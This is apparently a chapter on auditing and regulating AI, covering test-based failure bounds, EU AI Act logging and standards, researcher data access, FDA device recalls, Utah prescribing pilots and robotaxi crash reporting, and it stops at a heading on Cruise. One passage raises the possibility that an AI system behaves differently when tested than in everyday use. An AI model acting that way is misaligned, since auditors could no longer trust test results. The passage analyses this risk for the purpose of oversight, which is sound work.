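Suppose an auditor puts *n* independent questions to a chatbot and it handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*). Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, and the bound is

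*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The table applies the bound to a chatbot with 10 million uses a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

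So even 30,000 tests without a failure are consistent with as many as 1,000 failures a day. The bound is the highest rate the evidence allows, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower, or zero. A single failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

Casper and colleagues warn that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. One demanding assumption behind the 3 ÷ *n* bound is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real conversation in a hundred is in a language the auditor never tried, and the chatbot fails in 5% of those. All 30,000 of the auditor's tests may pass, but the overall failure rate is at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. That is five times the supposed maximum and means 5,000 failures a day.

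The tests must also be independent. An auditor could reach 30,000 by rewording 300 questions a hundred times each, but if the chatbot's mistakes depend mainly on the topic, those tests would show little more than the original 300. The bound also doesn't cover people who are trying to cause a failure, because they don't pick questions at random. Someone who finds a question that works can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

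An AI system, or the company behind it, may behave differently during a test than in everyday use. A clean test result is therefore good evidence about everyday use only if the auditor has separate reasons to think that behavior is the same in both.

### Versions, logs and overrides

The bound applies only to the version the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when the system changes in a way that matters, which requires someone to notice the change. A hiring tool changes when the vendor retrains its ranking model, when the frontier developer replaces the underlying language model, or when the retailer moves the cut-off. Without a dated record of each change, nobody can tell which applicants the audited version scored. Old versions also have to remain available. Charnock and colleagues note that other evaluators can independently repeat a test only if they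 can still access the same model after it has been replaced.

Take an applicant whom the retailer turned down on 3 March and who complains in June. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need:

- the application as it arrived, and what the parser extracted from it
- the versions of the parser and models, their standing instructions, and the cut-off in force that day
- the score and rank that the tool produced
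- what the recruiter saw and did, including any decision to overrule the tool, with the time and the reason

Without the parser's output, an outside reviewer could mistake a misread employment date for harsh scoring by the ranking model. The reviewer also needs the original score because many language models can give different answers to the same input, so rerunning the case may not reproduce it.

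In New York, the record of recruiters' overrides could help determine whether Local Law 144 covers an employer that says it gives the tool's score no special weight. If recruiters had followed the tool in 998 of 1,000 logged cases, an outsider could ask the employer to explain why, though the recruiters might have agreed with the tool on the merits each time.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most hiring tools, so that they automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

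Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the Act gives the purpose of the log but doesn't list the fields it must contain, so two vendors could keep very different records and both believe that they comply. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because an applicant may need that long to suspect that software was the reason for a string of rejections, and the logging duty doesn't give the applicant a right to see the log.

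Agents carry out long tasks by themselves, which makes them harder to audit. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task, each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and any wrong step ruins the task. The chance that the task fails is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. An auditor who has found single steps reliable may therefore know little about the reliability of whole tasks, which take much longer to test.

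Reconstructing an agent's decision is harder too. If an agent rejects an applicant after reading a web page about them, the investigator needs the page as it stood then, as well as a record of every action the agent took and every tool it used. Rerunning the agent seldom shows what happened, because a small difference at step 10 can change everything it does afterwards. With several agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, the cause may lie in a message that one sent to another. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers investigated that attack for six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They had access to records but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

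### Trade secrets, terms of service and safe harbours

Good records help only if outsiders are legally allowed to see them. Trade secrecy kept the Wisconsin court from examining COMPAS, and developers of frontier models raise the same objection to opening their systems to inspection. The worry is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that even the word probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and some of its design to an outsider.

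Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can examine a model thoroughly without taking a copy. A developer could let them run any analysis on its own servers, as long as the weights stay there. It could also give them a mock model for developing tests, then run those tests on the real one. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. A simpler option is for auditors to work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit them. A buyer with enough bargaining power can write audit rights into its contract, but a rejected applicant or an academic has no contract to negotiate.

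Researchers who test a product uninvited usually have to accept its terms of service, which may forbid automated queries or scraping (collecting data from web pages with software). Researchers who break the terms can lose their accounts or be taken to court. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, write that X has sued researchers aggressively over data access and that Facebook threatened the non-profit AlgorithmWatch in 2021. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which has tried without success to get data from X.

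A safe harbour would protect researchers from such penalties if they act in good faith and meet stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted" safe harbours for safety research and auditing, available only to those who follow established good practice, and drafted so that victims of real harm can still hold someone liable. The conditions are hard to set. If the company decides who counts as a genuine researcher, it can shut out its critics, but without any conditions, anyone caught attacking a model could claim to have been studying it. Having an outside body rule on eligibility would avoid both problems, though it would add some delay. The protection would have to cover loss of account access as well as lawsuits, because a company can end a study by locking the researcher out.

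The EU now gives qualified researchers something close to a safe harbour for scraping public data from platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. The Commission held that terms of service barring qualified researchers from scraping public data contradict Article 40 of the Act. Marsh and Seiling read the decision to mean that these researchers don't need permission beforehand. A platform that detects the scraping may still block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify.

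### Article 40 so far

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, both limited to the study of "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. Researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see on its site, and to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on requests for internal data. For most of these platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

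The public-data route has been open since 2023. According to Marsh and Seiling's account of the Commission's decision, X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months and approved none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7% of them. It mentioned only three employees who handled requests, all part-time. It also turned away researchers based outside the EU, though the rule contains no such condition. The Commission ordered X to give qualified researchers free access and to stop using these grounds for refusal. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the duty, though it required X only to share posts that were already public. The Commission has also accepted commitments from AliExpress on public data.

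Internal data could reveal much more, such as how a company flags content or what its own experiments found. Researchers have been able to apply for access to this data since October 2025. *Coimisiún na Meán's Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven requirements. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and protect the data. They must also show that they need the requested data, that their research concerns systemic risk in the EU, and that they will publish the results free of charge.

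Goanta and Iamnitchi applied with a colleague, on the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator refused because the application had failed five of the seven requirements. The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because it had sent the documents in a language that isn't official in Ireland. They accept much of the blame and say they applied before the regulators had issued much guidance. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. If they could fail on so many points, a researcher without legal help has little chance. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating an application as a legal proceeding that needs the university's lawyers, data-protection officers and security staff from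 the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official's statement that nobody had yet obtained any data. No application had been approved by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller said that regulators work through several rounds of questions with applicants, and their caution is understandable given how much personal information the data may contain. But after more than ten months, the route had produced applications and guidance documents but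 no research.

ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine in August 2026 extends Article 40 to a leading AI product for the first time. A researcher could in principle ask OpenAI for internal records of how often ChatGPT gives users false information about an election, but would have to guess what records OpenAI keeps. The Act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller described the existing ones as highly superficial. Article 40 covers only services that the Commission has designated (European Commission, 2025), so researchers cannot use it to request data about a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's credit model.

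## Technical standards and conformity assessment

For the riskier AI products that Article 40 doesn't cover, the European Union relies on conformity assessment, a procedure that establishes before sale whether a product meets the law's requirements. The company that makes an AI system usually carries out the assessment itself. It can follow technical standards, in which expert committees set out what a product or an organisation must do, so the assessment's value depends heavily on what those standards require.

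### Management standards and performance standards

A management standard covers how an organisation works, such as who approves a release and how staff handle complaints, so a company can meet it in full and still sell a dangerous product. A performance standard sets a result that the product must reach in a defined test.

Suppose a company makes software that listens to calls to the fire brigade and ranks them by urgency. Its written procedure says that the software must mark at least 90% of calls about real fires as urgent. Engineers test it on 1,000 recorded calls, a manager signs the report, and the company files it. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

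| Callers | Calls about real fires | Marked urgent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| People with a strong foreign accent | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The software passes with 92%, and an auditor who compares the company's records with its procedure would find nothing wrong. But the software misses 35% of fires reported by people with a strong accent and only 5% of those reported by native speakers. A stricter management standard could require the company to check each group separately, but the company could still record the gap, judge it acceptable and release the same software. The software would fail a performance standard that required 90% for every group.

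But performance standards are harder to write because each use needs its own test. A test for fire calls, for example, is useless for hiring software. A company can also tune its product to the test, and a test that used recordings from a town with few immigrants would hide the problem. A management standard applies to any product, even after the product changes. The fire brigade's callers would be safest if the company had to meet both kinds of standard.

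### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is one of the best-known documents on managing AI. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose safeguards from a reference list and justify any it leaves out, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds.

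An organisation can then pay a certification body to check all this. The assessors first read the documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation proposes which activities the certificate will cover, so a buyer should check that the certificate includes the product on offer.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance and comes with no certificate. It groups the work into four functions:

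- govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks and give them authority
- map: work out who will use the system, who could be hurt and how
- measure: choose tests for those risks and run them
- manage: decide what to do about the results, and keep watching

If the fire-call company had used the framework well, it would probably have found the accent problem, because a team that lists the people who call the fire brigade is likely to think of immigrants. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so the company could have found the problem and still released the software.

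No published study appears to show that ISO/IEC 42001 certification or use of the NIST framework makes AI systems behave better. A certificate is evidence of compliance, the second-weakest grade of evidence, and a company's statement that it follows the NIST framework is weaker still unless somebody checks it. A researcher could compare products' error rates before and after their makers were certified. But careful companies are probably more likely to apply for certification, so a difference between certified and uncertified companies would not by itself show that certification caused it.

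### The EU route for a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The company that puts such a system on the market under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, goes through these steps:

1. It works out whether the system is high-risk. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, if the AI is the product or a safety component and the product needs outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, biometrics and emergency calls. A provider that believes its listed system poses no significant risk can treat it as exempt, but must document its reasons and register the system.
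2. It meets the requirements for the system, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system.
3. It looks for harmonised standards, the European standards written at the Commission's request to turn these requirements into technical detail. Following them is optional.
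4. If it follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, it gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the system does not conform.
5. It assesses the system itself or brings in a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU country has designated for this work.
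6. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for the claim.
7. It puts the CE mark on the product or its documents. It also enters most Annex III systems in an EU database.
8. It monitors the system in use, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

The presumption does not make a faulty product lawful. If a fire brigade complained about missed calls, the authorities could still investigate and order a correction. But they would have to prove the fault, whereas without the presumption, the company would have to explain how it had met the requirement.

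Few of the uses in Annex III need an outside assessor. The rules vary by type of system:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit, education, emergency calls and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as face recognition for identifying people | A notified body, though a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess the system itself |
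| Lifts, medical devices and other products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the law on that product requires, in many cases a notified body |
| General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots | Nobody, because the models themselves need no conformity assessment |

The maker of the fire-call software can therefore declare that it complies and sell it without outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also makes clear that classifying the AI in a physical product as high-risk doesn't automatically require assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option if it also applies harmonised standards, or substitutes written by the Commission,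 that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

Harmonised standards can remove the need for an outside assessor as well as shift the burden of proof. Makers of face-recognition systems will be able to choose self-assessment once standards for all the requirements are available.

The same regulation moved machinery from this procedure to the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by August 2028.

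### Notified bodies

A notified body needs a designation that matches the type of AI it will assess. The 2026 regulation lists codes for these designations, tied to product laws, biometric systems or the underlying technology, so that a body competent only in lifts can't certify neural networks.

It isn't clear how many bodies EU countries have designated under the AI Act, but a temporary measure in the regulation amending the Act suggests that new designations are scarce. Bodies already designated under product laws, such as those that assess medical devices, may assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amending regulation lists delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements as one reason for changing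 the Act.

The temporary arrangement ends about six months before the high-risk duties for products start in August 2028. It can therefore help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but the EU will need fully designated bodies by the time the duties apply. A single application for both laws should speed up designation.

### The first cited standard

In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

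The first harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It appears to be the only standard cited for the Act so far. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it contains requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, and applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems.

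The committee did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies already knew, because the European Commission ruled that it differed too much from the AI Act in purpose and in its definition of "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A missed fire call is a serious risk under the Act even if the software company never loses a customer over it. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to consider effects on people, so the gap is narrower in practice than the definitions suggest, but a certificate under it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

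EN 18286 is still a management standard. Before it was adopted, Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it was meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The fire-call company can now gain that presumption for its procedures, but no cited standard yet specifies how to test whether the software is accurate enough.

ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work and took part in the drafting, is more hopeful. It expects "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A procedure that makes companies look for unfairness could have that effect, but nobody has had time to measure it.

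The remaining standards could be more demanding. The Commission reviews drafts against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests, clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the standards' structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

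The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went out for comment only in May 2026, according to its cover page in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft of EN 18286 was circulating by January 2026, judging by the date on the Slovenian edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so it took at least nine months to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18228 could get there in early 2027, but it may well take longer because people disagree more about acceptable risk than about complaint procedures.

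### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. Regulation 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline.

| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
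| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the regulation, the old date was not justified because delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities would have raised companies' costs too much. The European Commission gave much the same reasons when it proposed the changes, and also mentioned the lack of designated assessment bodies.

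There is a good case that the delay was necessary. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Without standards defining that level, in August 2026 one company could have tested its fire-call software on 10,000 calls and a competitor on 50, and both could have declared that they conformed. Some countries had no authority to decide which was right. Companies that wanted to comply would have paid lawyers for their best guess at what the Act required, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. Providers of biometric systems faced a worse problem. Without harmonised standards, they must use a notified body, and if they can't find one with the right designation, they can't lawfully put a new system on the market.

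The delay arguably weakened protection, because harmonised standards were always optional and a company doesn't need one to keep logs, tell users about known faults or let a person overrule the system. The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 are among those postponed, so rejected job applicants will wait until December 2027 for records that vendors could have kept from August 2026. The shortage of notified bodies also doesn't justify delaying the rules for hiring or credit software, because its makers assess it themselves.

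The exemption for older systems extends the effects of the delay beyond 16 months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties start, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could be sold to a thousand more employers in 2029 under the same exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually, and the original Act gave them until August 2030. Vendors often change their software, so many will lose the exemption, but the exemption gives them a reason to describe each change as minor.

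Late standards also gave more time to the companies whose experts help write them. That doesn't show that anyone worked slowly on purpose. But the regulation's assurance that it does not reduce protection is hard to accept for the extra months, even though discrimination and data-protection law still apply.

The argument for delay is convincing for systems that need an outside assessor but much weaker for others. The EU could have postponed the duties that depend on technical tests and kept the original date for simpler ones such as logging. Companies would have disliked having two sets of deadlines for the same product, but affected people would have had some protection sooner.

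### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set "essential requirements" for products in legislation and left the technical detail to standards committees. This arrangement suits questions such as how close a guard must sit to a saw blade, where engineers can measure the danger and nearly everyone agrees that workers should be protected from injury.

The AI Act relies on committees for guidance on less technical matters. Providers must reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights, until those that remain are "acceptable". An engineer can establish that the fire-call software misses 35% of fires reported by people with strong accents, but engineering can't settle whether a city may use it anyway because it answers everyone faster, or how large a gap between groups counts as discrimination.

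Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took the issue in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in making such standards available. If the standards are law, the group argued, the public should know who writes them. It asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and it complained that a few large companies dominated the work.

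Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or employer without that person's consent. The organizations' internal platform lists each expert only under the national standards body that appointed them. A tech company's employee could therefore help draft a rule on acceptable risk and be listed only as a delegate of a national body, such as Germany's.

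In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission said it did not hold the membership documents. It argued that the court's reasoning did not extend to minutes and drafts, because a draft has no legal effect before it is cited. It also argued that releasing the minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It pointed to several safeguards. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and it reviews each finished standard before citing it. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard afterwards.

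The Commission also disputed that industry dominates, citing a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure may understate industry's presence, because an independent could be a consultant with corporate clients. The complaint had sought information about such ties. A group's share of the experts also doesn't measure its influence. The Commission acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms find the length and cost of the process difficult. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

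Smaller interests do take part, however. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also reasonably argues that industry experts know how the systems work and that companies will be the main users of the standards.

In April 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important questions about transparency remained open. She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration. Anjinho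 found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

The decision clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't settle whether a committee should make these choices. The Commission checks a standard against the Act, which doesn't specify how many missed fire calls are acceptable. The Commission also says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law. A reviewer could therefore approve either a permissive threshold or a strict one with equal justification.

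Elected politicians can't set an error rate for every product, and without a standard, each vendor decides what is acceptable. Leaving the question to an open committee is better than that. It would be more workable for lawmakers or the Commission to set the limits that involve rights, such as the largest permitted gap between groups of callers, and for the committee to design the test. The AI Act already lets the Commission write "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

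## Sector regulators: medicine, road vehicles and banking

Europe's rules for hiring and credit software don't apply until December 2027, but older regulators already control some AI under laws written for other products. Medical regulators decide whether a company may sell a device. Road authorities issue permits to operators of self-driving cars and oversee recalls. Bank supervisors oversee the institution that uses a model, regardless of who built it.

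| | Approval before sale | Permits and recalls | Continuing supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI product | Software that reads medical scans | Robotaxis | Credit-scoring models |
| Who answers to the regulator | The manufacturer | The operator or manufacturer | The bank |
| When the regulator mainly acts | Before sale, and before major changes | After incidents | Throughout the model's use |
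| Main weakness | Real use can differ from the test | The public is exposed before the regulator acts | Much depends on the bank's own staff |

### How the FDA clears an AI device

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls its sale. Most AI devices get to market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

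The FDA therefore compares the device with an older product, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans could run it on 300 stored scans that specialists have already read, and show that it finds as many strokes as a rival product. 510(k) clearance does not require prospective studies, in which researchers follow patients while doctors use the device, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A test on stored scans can't show whether a tired doctor will overlook a stroke because the software did not flag it.

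The FDA demands more from makers of the riskiest devices, who need premarket approval and usually have to run clinical trials to get it. A low- or moderate-risk device with no older equivalent can take a separate route called De Novo.

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that engineers want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new clearance. TechTarget reports that at the end of 2024 the agency finalised non-binding guidance meant to simplify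 the process.

The stroke company's plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version still finds at least 90% of strokes in test scans that the engineers never use for training. A version that finds 93% could go to hospitals that week. A version for children would need a new submission because the plan doesn't cover children.

This makes permission for each new version depend on a measured result, which New York's yearly audits of hiring tools don't do. But the manufacturer runs the test itself and can keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tries twenty retrained versions on the same scans and releases the best, some of that version's score may be luck.

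### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty, about 6%, were linked to 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so the evidence before sale had failed to reveal many faults that appeared soon afterwards.

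One fault can lead to several recall numbers, and one recall number can cover several devices, so the 182 recalls don't necessarily represent 182 separate faults. Lee and colleagues therefore counted recalls in more than one way. A recall doesn't always require hospitals to return anything, because the manufacturer can often correct software in place.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on the study, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, MedTech Dive reports. But 510(k) clearance doesn't require trials, and many devices that were never recalled also lack them, so that fact proves little by itself. The difference in recall rates is better evidence, though a manufacturer that pays for a trial may also be more careful in other ways. TechTarget reports that most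 of the recalls involved publicly traded companies, which may simply have more customers to notice faults.

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. But a separate analysis of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, is consistent with the study's findings. It links missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. It also estimates that devices with problems of incorrect use had 3.3 times the usual hazard of recall (the rate at which devices not yet recalled are recalled). The interval for that estimate is 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to very large.

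Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because a company can recall a device only after somebody notices a problem. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that even AI programs with strong evidence before sale "frequently" did worse in varied clinical settings. A hospital may never report that its stroke software has gradually become less accurate, in which case the device's record won't show the problem. These studies show that the FDA's system gets manufacturers to correct devices, but they don't measure whether patients did better as a result.

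In a Johns Hopkins news release quoted in Optometry Times (2025), Dai said regulators should either require proper human studies before sale or "give approvals that expire" unless evidence shows the device works. Trials before sale would catch more faults, but they would delay patients' access to useful devices, and a small company might not be able to afford them. Expiring approvals would let a company earn money from the device while it collects the evidence, but early patients would bear more of the risk.

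### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried a version of the expiring approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax particular state rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, for fees that start at $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by physicians:

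| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions after the fact |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but in the second, the patient may already be using the cream. Each step provides modest evidence. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule for tests that find no failures, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without one, and 0.6% after 500.

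The checks could easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI gives one patient in 1,000 a cream that is unsafe for them, perhaps because it misreads an answer about pregnancy. The chance that the first 500 patients include no such case is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If a physician then checked 20 prescriptions a week, one of these mistakes would turn up about every 50 weeks, and the pilot lasts only 12 months unless the state extends it. This risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for heart drugs.

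The stages are also based on the number of patients rather than the number of mistakes. A limit that loosens in stages should have a second condition, such as a maximum error rate, so that too many errors in the first hundred cases delay the next stage. In Utah, whether errors cause a delay depends on the safety protocol attached to each company's agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using the relaxed rules for any service outside its proposal, advertising the arrangement as a state endorsement, or writing terms of service that disclaim its legal liability for harm. Nolla must report to the state, and auditors vetted by the office can receive patient data, without names, to check its results. An employer covered by New York's hiring law has no comparable duty to send results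 to the city.

An earlier Utah pilot lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines, for a $4 fee. Accounts of its safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's briefing, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. If the state counts each class separately, a good record on blood-pressure pills doesn't loosen the checks on antidepressants. Unlike a fixed weekly sample, a 10% sample also grows with the number of prescriptions.

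Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers Doctronic's safeguards meaningful. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the approach "a flawed regulatory playbook", while granting that renewals may look like a modest step. One reason for caution is that a renewal may be the only time all year that a doctor asks how a patient is. But patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine, so the pilot should be judged against the care they would otherwise have had. No such comparison appears to have been published for either pilot.

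### Crash reports, permits and recalls

No federal agency approves a self-driving car before it goes on American roads. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. States can also require permits. In California, a company needs one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or run cars without a driver.

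Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, a duty that most users of AI don't have. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

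The order covers crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Regulators have to learn about such cases in other ways.

A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix the defect free of charge. For a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, a recall can mean updating every car's software remotely overnight. The company must also file a public report on the fault and the remedy. Waymo has filed at least five recalls since December 2025.

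### The suspension of Cruise

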